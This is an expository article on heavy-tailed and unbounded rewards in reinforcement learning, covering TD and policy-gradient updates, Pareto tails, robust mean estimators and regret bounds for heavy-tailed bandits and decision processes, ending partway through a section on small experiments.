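# Heavy-tailed and unbounded rewards in reinforcement learning practice

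## How rewards drive learning, and what heavy-tailed and unbounded mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Its uses range from playing video games to training language models. The reward defines the goal, and in most methods it also determines how far a single experience moves the program's parameters. If a designer chooses a reward only to express the goal, such as money earned, that choice also affects the size of each parameter update, so a few enormous rewards cause a few enormous updates.

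### Rewards, returns and values

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, nowadays usually a neural network. Training aims to raise the whole stream of later rewards and not only the next one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes that stream as the return:

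$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite if, as Murphy notes, the rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the reward doubles at every step, the sum grows without limit at the same discount.

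The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from that state, which is the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by probability. The value of an action in a state, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking that action there. The agent observes only individual returns, which vary by chance, and has to estimate these values from them. The part of the agent that does this is called the critic.

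### Why a large reward makes a large update

Most critics learn from temporal-difference (TD) errors. After each step the critic has two estimates of the same quantity, the old $V(s_t)$ and a fresher one made of the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the next state. The TD error is the gap between them, and the critic closes a fraction $\eta$ of it, the learning rate:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t$$

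Suppose the current estimate is 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the episode ends after one reward. A reward of 1 gives an error of −1 and moves the estimate to 1.9. A reward of 200 gives an error of 198 and moves the estimate to 21.8, and it then takes 23 rewards of 0 in a row to bring it back below 2. A neural-network critic makes this worse. The error multiplies the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, and because all states share the weights, one reward also shifts the estimates of unrelated states. The inflated value also enters the targets of the states that lead to this one.

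Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the update to the policy parameters $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term points toward making the action more likely, and the return multiplies it, so a single attempt that happened to have a return of 200 gets 200 times the weight of one with a return of 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, attributes the high variance of these updates to the small number of attempts used to estimate each return.

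The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, and a good one reduces the scatter of the updates. The common choice is the critic's $V(s)$. The difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In many actor-critic methods (the actor is the policy), the TD error serves as a one-sample estimate of the advantage, so the same number updates both the actor and the critic. Murphy points out that $Q$ and $V$ have similar magnitudes, which keeps their difference small and the steps moderate. This holds for ordinary rewards, but much less so for a rare, large one. If the baseline is 2, a reward of 200 still gives an advantage of 198.

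Updates are strictly proportional to rewards only under plain gradient descent. Agents used in practice often weaken this proportionality with techniques such as gradient clipping, loss functions that grow more slowly for large errors, and optimizers that rescale each step by the size of recent gradients. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) mention all three in *Return-based Scaling* as reasons why it matters where in an agent one corrects the scale.

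### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Someone who complains of badly behaved rewards may mean any of four things, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

**Large scale** is the mildest of these problems. A game that gives a reward of 1,000 for every coin instead of 1 is the same task in different units, and dividing the rewards by 1,000 restores the original scale. Scale causes trouble when practitioners use the same training settings on many tasks. On 57 Atari games, a standard testbed, Schaul and colleagues found a handful whose average training loss (roughly, the squared error of the critic) was below 0.01 and another handful where it was above 10,000. A learning rate that suits one end of that range is unlikely to suit the other, which is one reason practitioners often use reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed interval with the nearest end of the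 interval.

**Changing scale** means that a divisor that suits the rewards at one point in training no longer suits them later. As a policy improves, it reaches richer parts of a game and survives longer, and the losses in the Atari runs rose or fell substantially during training. The problem is sharpest at the first nonzero reward, because an agent that divides by the spread of past rewards has seen only zeros until then. Schaul and colleagues warn, "speaking from experience", that the agent must add the new reward to its statistics before any update uses it, because the update could otherwise be enormous. Distributed agents need particular care with this order, since many processes collect data at once.

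**Heavy tails** are a property of a distribution's shape, so changing the units of reward doesn't remove them. Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves the ratio of the largest reward to a typical one unchanged. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a random variable $X$ as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential distribution, however slowly the exponential decays.

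$$\limsup_{x \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(X > x)}{e^{-\mu x}} = \infty \quad \text{for all } \mu > 0$$

The uniform, normal and exponential distributions are not heavy-tailed by this test. Other communities reserve the term for power laws or for infinite variance. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the prices of financial instruments and the routing times of computer networks as examples of where such rewards arise. Heavy tails often come from multiplication. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, shows that the product of two independent exponential variables with rate $\mu$ is already heavy-tailed. The product exceeds $x$ whenever both factors exceed $\sqrt{x}$, and the chance of that falls only like $e^{-2\mu\sqrt{x}}$. Rewards that compound, such as the balance of an account that grows by a random percentage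 each day, may well be heavy-tailed for this reason.

A reward is **unbounded** if it has no maximum, even if very large values are unlikely. A reward with normally distributed noise is unbounded, although a draw ten standard deviations from the mean almost never happens. A reward that rises by 1 at every step of an endless game is also unbounded, even though it involves no randomness. A truly heavy-tailed reward is always unbounded, because a reward with a maximum has zero probability of exceeding it, so its tail ends there. A bounded reward is not necessarily safe, as a worked example shows.

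### A reward with infinite variance

The standard heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto, or power law:

$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge x_{\min}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The moment of order $k$, the average of $X^k$, is finite only if $k < \alpha$. The mean is therefore finite only if $\alpha > 1$, and the variance only if $\alpha > 2$.

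A Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.5$ and a minimum of $x_{\min} = 2/3$ has a mean of $\alpha x_{\min}/(\alpha - 1) = 2$. Half of all draws fall below 1.06, and 81% fall below the mean. But quadrupling any threshold at or above the minimum makes rewards beyond it only eight times as rare ($4^{1.5} = 8$). A reward above 200 turns up about once in 5,200 draws. With an exponential distribution of the same mean, it would turn up less than once in $10^{43}$ draws.

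The variance of $X$ is infinite, because the part of the average of $X^2$ that comes from values up to $M$ grows like $\sqrt{M}$, without limit. Any actual sample has a finite standard deviation, but it keeps rising in jumps as data accumulate, which is a problem for a method that divides by it.

The mean does exist, so the sample average converges to 2, only slowly. With finite variance, the error of an average over $n$ draws shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. For heavier tails Wierman gives the generalized central limit theorem, under which the sum of $n$ draws strays from its expected value by an amount of order $n^{1/\alpha}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the error of the average:

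$$n^{1/1.5 \,-\, 1} = n^{-1/3}$$

Halving the error thus takes 8 times the data instead of 4, and a tenfold improvement takes 1,000 times the data instead of 100.

Theorists often state their assumptions in terms of moments instead of the tail index. Zhuang and Sui require only that the moment of order $1+\epsilon$ be finite for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The error of the robust mean estimators they use (averages that a few extreme samples cannot move far) then shrinks like $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. At $\epsilon = 1$ this is the usual $n^{-1/2}$. For a tail index of 1.5, $\epsilon$ must stay below 0.5, and the rate approaches $n^{-1/3}$ as $\epsilon$ approaches that limit. Knowing only that a distribution is heavy-tailed does not determine the rate, since the lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed by the exponential test but has finite moments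 of every order.

One draw usually accounts for most of a large error. In the example, one draw in 1,000 exceeds 67, and such a draw alone adds 0.067 to an average over 1,000. One draw in a million exceeds 6,667, which adds 0.0067 to an average over a million. Those contributions shrink like $n^{-1/3}$ themselves, in step with the error as a whole. Wierman calls this the catastrophe principle and illustrates it with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, a good many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity. For the Pareto and most other common heavy-tailed distributions, the principle has an exact form for large $t$:

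$$\Pr(X_1 + \dots + X_n > t) \approx n \Pr(X_1 > t)$$

When rewards are heavy-tailed, the chance that their total is huge is about the same as the chance that at least one of them is huge. A surprisingly good batch of episodes therefore often contains one extraordinary episode and many ordinary ones. The policy update then reinforces whatever actions the agent took in the extraordinary episode, whether or not they were useful.

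If the same reward is capped at one million, it is bounded, every moment is finite, and the standard deviation is about 47. By the formal definition, its tail is no longer heavy. But only about one draw in 1.8 billion reaches the cap, so an agent that learns from a few million rewards is very unlikely to encounter it, and its averages converge as slowly as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) face this problem with language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Language models accept inputs of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and a reward computed from them has a maximum and cannot be formally heavy-tailed. They therefore count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed model fits it well over its range. That seems the right standard in practice, because a bound helps to the extent that the data are likely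 to reach it.

### The steady option and the rare prize

Most of the difficulty also appears in a much simpler problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of two options. The steady option always gives a reward of 1. The rare-prize option gives 200 with probability 1 in 100 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 2, twice that of the steady option, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 200^2 - 2^2} \approx 20$.

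An agent that wants the highest average should choose the rare-prize option every time, but learning this can take many tries. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 tries of that option contain no prize. The average so far is then 0, and an agent that goes by averages picks the steady option. After 250 tries, the rare-prize option still has the lower average 29% of the time, because a single prize in 250 tries brings its average only to 0.8. The standard error of the estimate takes about 1,600 tries to fall to half the difference between the two means.

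The rare prize is not heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum of 200 and a finite variance. But it resembles a heavy-tailed reward in the respect that matters early in training, since all of its mean comes from an event the agent may not have seen yet. It is also simple enough to work through by hand. Later sections show which of the two options an agent ends up choosing under each method. A designer who cannot tolerate long stretches without reward may well want the steady option, but it is worrying if a method reverses the agent's choice when the designer only meant to stabilize training.

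### The kinds of evidence

Theorems hold for every problem that meets their assumptions, including the worst case, but those assumptions usually exclude neural networks. In small controlled experiments, researchers know the correct answer and can vary one feature of the reward at a time, although the results may not carry over to larger systems. Benchmarks such as Atari test full-sized agents, but reward size, reward frequency and episode length all differ between games, so it is hard to tell why a method helped. Simulations of risk-sensitive training, in which the agent optimizes something other than the average return, show the effect of changing the objective in an environment whose probabilities the researcher has set.

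Tails are hard to measure because the events that matter most are the rarest in the data. Nair and colleagues describe how researchers reported heavy tails in the structure of the internet and of power networks, findings that later work refuted, and they advise against trusting any single estimation method. Training runs with language models are closest to current practice but cost too much to repeat often. Observing agents on long tasks can reveal behavior that nobody had thought to test for, but the behavior usually has several possible causes and there is no way to separate them.

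## Theory: how much harder learning becomes when rewards are heavy-tailed

An agent that wants the highest mean reward has to estimate means from samples, and much of the theory of heavy-tailed rewards consists of building better estimators of the mean into learning algorithms. The proofs need a guarantee that the estimate lies within a given distance of the true mean, except with some small probability $\delta$. An agent makes thousands of estimates, and one bad one can mislead it for a long time, so $\delta$ has to be very small, and the plain average of heavy-tailed rewards does badly under that requirement.

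### Estimating a mean from heavy-tailed samples

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, worked out how badly. Suppose the central moment of order $1+\varepsilon$, the average of $|X-\mu|^{1+\varepsilon}$, is at most $v$. Then the error of a plain average of $n$ samples and the error of a robust estimate stay, except with probability $\delta$, below

$$\text{plain: } \left(\frac{3v}{\delta\, n^{\varepsilon}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} \qquad \text{robust: } v^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} \left(\frac{c\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}}$$

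where $c$ is a constant that depends on the estimator. Both errors shrink with $n$ at the same rate, so a robust estimator does not repeal the slow convergence described earlier. The difference lies in $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a failure probability of one in a million, $\delta$ multiplies the plain average's error by 10,000 and the robust one's by about 2.4. Nor is the first formula merely pessimistic. Bubeck and colleagues exhibit a reward, usually 0 and very rarely huge, for which the plain average really is that unreliable, up to a constant factor.

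The simplest of their three robust estimators is the truncated mean. It needs an upper bound $u$ on the raw moment, the average of $|X|^{1+\varepsilon}$. Taking the samples in order, it replaces the $t$-th one with 0 if its size exceeds $(ut/\log(1/\delta))^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, then averages all the samples, including the zeros. The threshold rises with $t$, so larger values are kept later in the sequence. For the rare-prize option, which pays 200 once in 100 tries, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $u = 400$. At $\delta = 0.01$ the threshold first reaches 200 on the 461st try, so any earlier prize is counted as 0.

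The median of means splits the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. Suppose fifteen rewards fall into five blocks: (1, 3, 2), (0, 2, 1), (2, 200, 2), (4, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 4). The block averages are 2, 1, 68, 2 and 3, and their median is 2. The plain average is 15.2, but it would have been 2 if the 200 had been another 2. With enough samples per block, each block average's error exceeds the permitted error with probability at most 1/4. The median can be too high only if at least half the block averages are too high, and for $k$ independent blocks the chance of that is at most $e^{-k/8}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, the number of blocks has to grow with $\log(1/\delta)$, and the bound gives 37 blocks for $\delta = 0.01$.

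The median gives the right answer here if the 200 was a fluke, but the wrong one if the mean comes from occasional prizes of 200. After 250 tries of the rare-prize option, split into five blocks of 50, at least three blocks contain no prize 69% of the time, so the estimate is exactly 0. The plain average ranks the option below the steady one only 29% of the time. With 37 blocks, the median estimate is more likely than not to be 0 until the option has been tried about 2,550 times.

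Catoni's estimator, named after the statistician Olivier Catoni, starts from a different description of the average: it is the number $m$ for which the differences $X_i - m$ sum to zero. Catoni passes each difference through a curve $\psi$ that is nearly straight around zero and can grow as slowly as a logarithm far from it, and solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi\big(a\,(X_i - m)\big) = 0, \qquad a \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n v}}$$

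One permitted curve is $\log(1 + x + x^2/2)$ for positive $x$ and $-\log(1 - x + x^2/2)$ for negative $x$. A scaled difference of 100 then counts as only 8.5. The method requires a finite variance and a known bound $v$ on it. The error stays below $2\sqrt{v\log(1/\delta)/n}$, which has a much smaller constant than the bound for the median of means.

### What heavy tails cost a bandit

The simplest learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of $K$ options with fixed reward distributions. The choice between the steady option and the rare prize is one example. Theorists score an algorithm by its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with always picking the best option.

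A robust estimator alone would often choose the steady option, as the figure of 69% suggests. Bubeck and colleagues therefore put it inside an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. At time $t$ the agent picks the option with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu + v^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} \left(\frac{c \log t^2}{s}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the robust estimate and $s$ counts the tries of that option so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an option with few tries, so the agent returns to it even if its estimate is 0. The rule sets $\delta = 1/t^2$, and a plain average would then need a bonus that grows like a power of $t$.

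Under this rule, an option whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best adds regret of order $(v/\Delta)^{1/\varepsilon}\log T$ over $T$ tries. If the variance is finite, this is the same order as for bounded rewards. If the variance is infinite, regret still grows only logarithmically with $T$, but it rises faster as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks. Halving the gap doubles the regret at $\varepsilon = 1$ and quadruples it at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

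The constants matter as well. Over a million tries, an agent that always picks the steady option instead of the rare prize loses 1,000,000. Putting the running example into the theorems of Bubeck and colleagues gives these ceilings on regret:

| Estimator in the UCB rule | What the agent must know | Memory per option | Ceiling on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated mean | raw second moment at most 400 | constant | about 177,000 |
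| Median of means | variance at most 396 | grows with $\log(1/\delta)$ | about 2,100,000 |
| Catoni | variance at most 396 | all past rewards | about 44,000 |

At this horizon, the median-of-means upper bound on regret is above the worst possible loss, so it is of no use to a designer. Actual regret may be far lower than these upper bounds. The truncated mean is also flawed because it truncates around zero, so adding 1,000 to every reward can change the agent's choices.

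No algorithm can do much better in general. The proof uses two options that both give a reward of $1/g$, one with probability $g^{1+\varepsilon}$ and the other with half that probability, where $g = (2\Delta)^{1/\varepsilon}$. For a gap of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one option gives 25 once in 125 tries on average and the other gives 25 once in 250. An algorithm can tell them apart only by counting these rewards, which are rare. Any algorithm that does reasonably well on all such problems has a long-run regret of at least $0.4\log T/\Delta^{1/\varepsilon}$ on this one. With the worst gap for a given $T$, regret is at least of order $K^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}\,T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$. Over a million tries, the factor $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ is 1,000 with finite variance ($\varepsilon = 1$) and 10,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

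Later work closed most of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen, 2021) gave an algorithm that matches the lower bound exactly in its leading term. The algorithm requires a lot of computation, but a batched version requires less. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) found the same $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ rate for bandits whose mean rewards are linear in known features.

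### When the agent does not know the moment bound

All these algorithms take $\varepsilon$ and a moment bound as inputs. Do and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Visible Tails* that these inputs are hard to do without because a run of small rewards may come from a poor option or from an excellent one whose large rewards have not appeared yet. Genalti and colleagues proved in 2024 that no algorithm without these inputs can match the regret possible with them unless it makes some further assumption.

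Do and Nguyen look for the weakest such assumption and propose a condition they call visibility. It requires that any set of outcomes with total probability $p$ no larger than some $q$ contribute to the mean at most a constant $a$ times the standard error of an average over about $1/p$ of the remaining rewards. If the agent has not seen those outcomes, a confidence interval computed from the observed spread and widened by a fixed factor still covers their contribution. The condition applies only to the best option.

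Pareto rewards meet the condition even with infinite variance, as long as the tail index is not too close to 1, because the moderately large rewards an agent does see have a wide spread. The rare prize is harder to learn about, although it is bounded. Every reward before the first prize is 0, so the observed spread is also 0, and the option's entire mean comes from a prize the agent hasn't seen. The option qualifies only if $q$ is below 1 in 100. The lower bound implies that an agent designed to handle all options of that kind must allow about $100\log T$ tries, or nearly 1,400 in a million, for a rival option that has given exactly the same reward every time. For a designer worried about missing rare prizes, the tail index therefore matters less than whether moderately good outcomes give warning of the very good ones.

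Their algorithm still needs $a$ and $q$ as inputs, and they prove that no strategy without those constants can achieve logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best option. Such a guarantee therefore still requires prior knowledge, though in a different and perhaps milder form.

### From bandits to decision processes

In a Markov decision process the agent's actions also influence which state comes next, and it has to learn those transition probabilities along with the rewards. With bounded rewards the transitions are the hard part, so hard that most analyses treat rewards as deterministic. Zhuang and Sui proved that heavy tails reverse this. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, some problem forces on any algorithm a regret of order

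$$(SA)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}}\; T^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}}$$

whereas the cost of learning transitions grows like $\sqrt{T}$. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1 the reward term eventually overtakes the other.

The construction combines two older ones. The first is a two-state process in which every action has the same small chance of moving the agent to the other state, except one, whose chance is slightly higher. Finding that action amounts to finding the one slightly biased coin among many. The second is the pair of rare prizes from the bandit proof. Zhuang and Sui put these prizes in the two-state process, so the agent in effect faces a heavy-tailed bandit with about $SA$ options. The result concerns long horizons, and in a process with many hard-to-reach states, learning the transitions can still be the main difficulty for a long time.

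The first algorithm, Heavy-UCRL2, modifies the standard method UCRL2, which keeps a confidence interval for every reward and every transition probability. At the start of each episode, it finds the most favorable process consistent with all the intervals, computes the best policy for that process and follows it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Heavy-UCRL2 changes only the reward estimate, replacing the plain average with a robust one. With valid intervals around a plain average, the reward bonus would grow as a power of time until it far exceeded the actual means, and the agent would end up exploring at random. With robust intervals, regret is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT} + (SAT)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the time the agent needs to get from any state to any other.

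Heavy-Q-Learning is model-free. Ordinary Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the reward plus the value of the next state. The heavy-tailed version truncates the reward, counting it as 0 if it exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of visits to $(s,a)$, and adds an exploration bonus for the remaining uncertainty. Only truncation works here, because a median of means would require going back over the whole history at every step. In episodic problems, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound in $S$, $A$ and $T$ up to logarithms, with a better dependence on $S$ and $A$ than Heavy-UCRL2. It requires knowing the largest mean reward in advance, because it starts every $Q$ value at the highest possible value.

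### Too many states to count

Both algorithms count visits to each state-action pair, which works poorly if the agent rarely sees the same state twice. The next step in the theory is to assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, also object to truncation because it depends on raw moments. A reward that is always 1,000 has a raw second moment of one million, even though its variance is zero.

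They fit the rewards by adaptive Huber regression instead. The Huber loss of a residual $x$ (the gap between the observed reward and the fitted one) is

$$\ell_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } |x| \le \tau \\ \tau|x| - \tau^2/2 & \text{if } |x| > \tau \end{cases}$$

so an outlier pulls on the fit with a force of at most $\tau$ however large it is. The threshold $\tau$ rises over time for infinite-variance rewards, roughly like $t^{1/6}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps the resulting algorithm, Heavy-LSVI-UCB, has a regret of order

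$$d\sqrt{H\,\mathcal{U}^*}\;K^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} + d\sqrt{H\,\mathcal{V}^*K}$$

up to logarithms. $\mathcal{U}^*$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\mathcal{V}^*$ the noise in the transitions, so both terms vanish in a deterministic problem. In the worst case the bound matches a lower bound that Huang and colleagues also prove. The price is a longer list of assumptions: the agent knows $\varepsilon$, and the central moments of the noise are themselves linear in the features.

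Regret theory of this kind relies on optimistic exploration, which few practical agents use. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) stays closer to practice by analyzing TD learning with a linear critic. It makes a one-line change to the algorithm so that the agent skips any update (the TD error times the feature vector) whose size exceeds a threshold $b_t$. Cayci and Eryilmaz call this gradient clipping, although the agent drops oversized updates instead of shrinking them to the threshold.

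Skipping introduces a bias, because large updates carry part of the mean. The size of that bias follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ bound the moment of order $1+\varepsilon$ of the updates. Every skipped update $g$ is larger than $b_t$, so $|g| \le |g|^{1+\varepsilon}/b_t^{\varepsilon}$, and averaging this gives the first of two limits:

$$\text{bias} \le u\,b_t^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{mean square of the updates kept} \le u\,b_t^{1-\varepsilon}$$

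A higher threshold reduces the bias but increases the noise. Cayci and Eryilmaz raise it over time as $b_t = (ut)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$. With $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the threshold is 100 after 1,000 steps and 10,000 after a million, and the bound on the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A threshold fixed at 100, like the fixed reward clipping common in deep networks, would keep the bound at 0.1. The noise also grows, but slowly enough for small steps and averaging to control it. After $T$ steps, the mean squared error of the value estimates is of order $T^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, or about $T^{-\varepsilon}$ if no feature is redundant.

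Their natural actor-critic uses this critic to train a policy that picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Each round, the critic estimates the $Q$ values of the current policy, and the agent adds a multiple of the critic's averaged weights to the policy's weights. By their bound, halving the distance to the best policy takes about 64 times as much data if the variance is finite, and about 256 times as much at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

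### Logged data and hostile environments

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot explore. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applies the median of means to this setting in two methods. ROAM estimates how well a given policy would do, and ROOM searches for a good policy. The median of means also provides a measure of uncertainty for each value estimate. Offline methods usually penalize uncertain actions because the agent cannot test them, and ROOM follows this principle of pessimism. In the paper's experiments, both methods beat existing ones on logs with heavy-tailed rewards. But when an action's value comes from a rare, large reward, pessimism and the median both tend to lower its estimate. An optimistic bonus would lead an online agent to try the action again, whereas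 an offline agent is likely to settle on a steadier option unless the log is long.

The results so far assume fixed reward distributions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption. They work with losses, which the agent minimizes, and let an adversary choose new loss distributions in every episode in response to the agent's earlier actions. Their algorithms do not require advance knowledge of whether the distributions are fixed or chosen by an adversary. Regret over $T$ episodes is of order $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ against an adversary, but only $\log T$ with fixed distributions. If the agent also has to learn the transitions, the orders become $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{T}$ and $\log^2 T$, respectively.

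The main technique is again a moving threshold. An agent that sees losses only for the states and actions it visits has to divide each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state and action, which magnifies outliers in rarely visited ones. Chen and colleagues therefore skip any loss above a multiple of $(t\,x)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $x$ is the visiting probability, so the threshold is lowest where the division magnifies losses most. They then subtract a bonus to make up for the skipped losses.

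The version for unknown transitions requires that the average loss not be negative after one discards all losses larger than any given size. Losses such as network delays always satisfy this condition. A windfall can violate it, and the rare prize does if one enters it as a loss of −200. Zhuang and Sui had already stated a logarithmic bound for Heavy-UCRL2, in continuing problems with unknown transitions and fixed distributions. Chen and colleagues present their $\log^2 T$ as the first polylogarithmic bound for heavy-tailed processes with unknown transitions, but their advance is to cover the episodic setting and to handle adversaries with the same algorithm.

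### The simulations behind the theorems

Zhuang and Sui tested their two tabular algorithms on small artificial processes. In SixArms, six outer states surround a starting state, and each gives a reward for one particular action. One gives a normally distributed reward with mean 1.2, and the other five give rewards with means from 1.2 to 2.0 and a tail index of 1.1. In DoubleChain, the agent chooses between two corridors. One ends in a reliable reward of about 0.5, the other in a heavy-tailed reward with mean 1, after steps with an average reward of −0.1 each. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 episodes, with 30 random seeds. Episodes lasted 25 steps in SixArms and 10 in DoubleChain.

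Ordinary Q-learning and posterior sampling, a strong method for light-tailed problems, earned more at first. They then settled on worse options and never found the best one, while both heavy-tailed algorithms did. The theorems only partly explain this. The algorithms ran at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, where the regret bound grows like $T^{0.95}$, hardly slower than $T$, and Zhuang and Sui scaled the confidence intervals of all methods by tuned factors between 0.01 and 1. The noise was also symmetric, so truncation removed good and bad outliers nearly equally and barely shifted the means. Rare large rewards would have been a harder test because those outliers are all on one side.

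Heavy-DQN applies the idea to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates $Q$ values with a neural network. It truncates rewards at $(C\,n)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $C$ is a tuned coefficient and $n$ is an approximate visit count from hashing similar states together. The test task was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with symmetric noise (tail index 1.1, scale 5) added to the reward. Over 24 seeds, Heavy-DQN quickly came close to the best policy, while agents with no clipping or with the best fixed clipping range (−5 to 5) got stuck in worse policies.

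With the best coefficient, $C = 0.015$, the threshold stays below 1 until the agent has visited a pair 67 times. Standard MountainCar gives a reward of $-1$ at every step. Setting most early rewards to 0 makes unfamiliar actions look better than they are, which may have helped exploration apart from any protection against outliers. The experiment has no control to separate the two effects.

Cayci and Eryilmaz used one-sided noise, a Pareto variable minus its mean. In a random process with 64 states and a tail index of 1.4, the error of ordinary TD learning did not shrink and sometimes grew, even with small steps, averaging and a cap on the size of the weights. Ordinary TD learning failed again at a tail index of 1.2, both in a random process with 256 states and, over 1,000 trials, in a random walk around a circle of 256 states. In the 256-state random process, the robust version, given the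 same states and rewards, avoided the large errors in every run. These tests are better evidence than tests with symmetric noise, because the outliers here account for much of the mean. For the same reason, the bias can fade slowly. At a tail index of 1.2 the Pareto variable has a mean of 6, and values above 1,000, which occur about once in 4,000 draws, contribute 1.5 of it.

### Where the assumptions fail in deep learning

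The assumption of a known moment bound is the first to fail. Practitioners don't know $\varepsilon$ and $u$ in advance, and in reinforcement learning these values can change as the policy improves and reaches rewards that earlier data did not contain. Heavy-DQN tunes $C$ separately for each environment, which is reasonable engineering, but the theorem no longer applies.

A finite mean is a more basic requirement. If the tail index is 1 or less, sample averages do not converge, and the option with the highest mean may be undefined. Truncating the rewards still gives a finite average, but its value depends on the threshold. A maximum reward makes the mean finite but, as with the capped Pareto reward, helps little if the observed rewards never reach that maximum.

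The tabular results also need visit counts, but an agent that sees camera images may never meet the same state twice. Counts of hashed states can serve as a substitute, but their quality depends on which states the hash groups together. The linear results replace counts with features fixed in advance, while a deep network learns its features during training. Even with fixed features, Cayci and Eryilmaz have to add an error term if the true values are not linear in them, and more data does not remove that term. Their moment bound on the updates also assumes fixed features and capped weights. In a deep network, the gradient depends on weights that change during training, so updates can be heavy-tailed for reasons other than the reward, as measurements on the policy-gradient method PPO suggest.

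## Small controlled experiments: how large or noisy rewards distort exploration

Most practical agents keep running estimates of value, usually choose the option with the highest estimate, and occasionally choose at random. They have neither a robust estimator nor a carefully derived exploration bonus. We can work out on paper how a large reward affects such an agent when it chooses between the steady option and the rare prize.

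Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent already values the steady option at 1. The first prize raises the estimate for the rare-prize option from 0 to 20. Each loss then cuts that estimate by a tenth, so after 29 losses in a row it is 0.94. A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, now switches to the steady option, even though the rare-prize option is better. The chance of 29 losses in a row is $0.99^{29}$, or about 75%. Another prize before then only delays the switch, and on average the agent stays for about 35 tries. After the switch, the rare-prize estimate stays below 1 because the agent no longer tries that option. The steady option pays exactly 1 every time, so its estimate stays at 1 and the agent never switches back.

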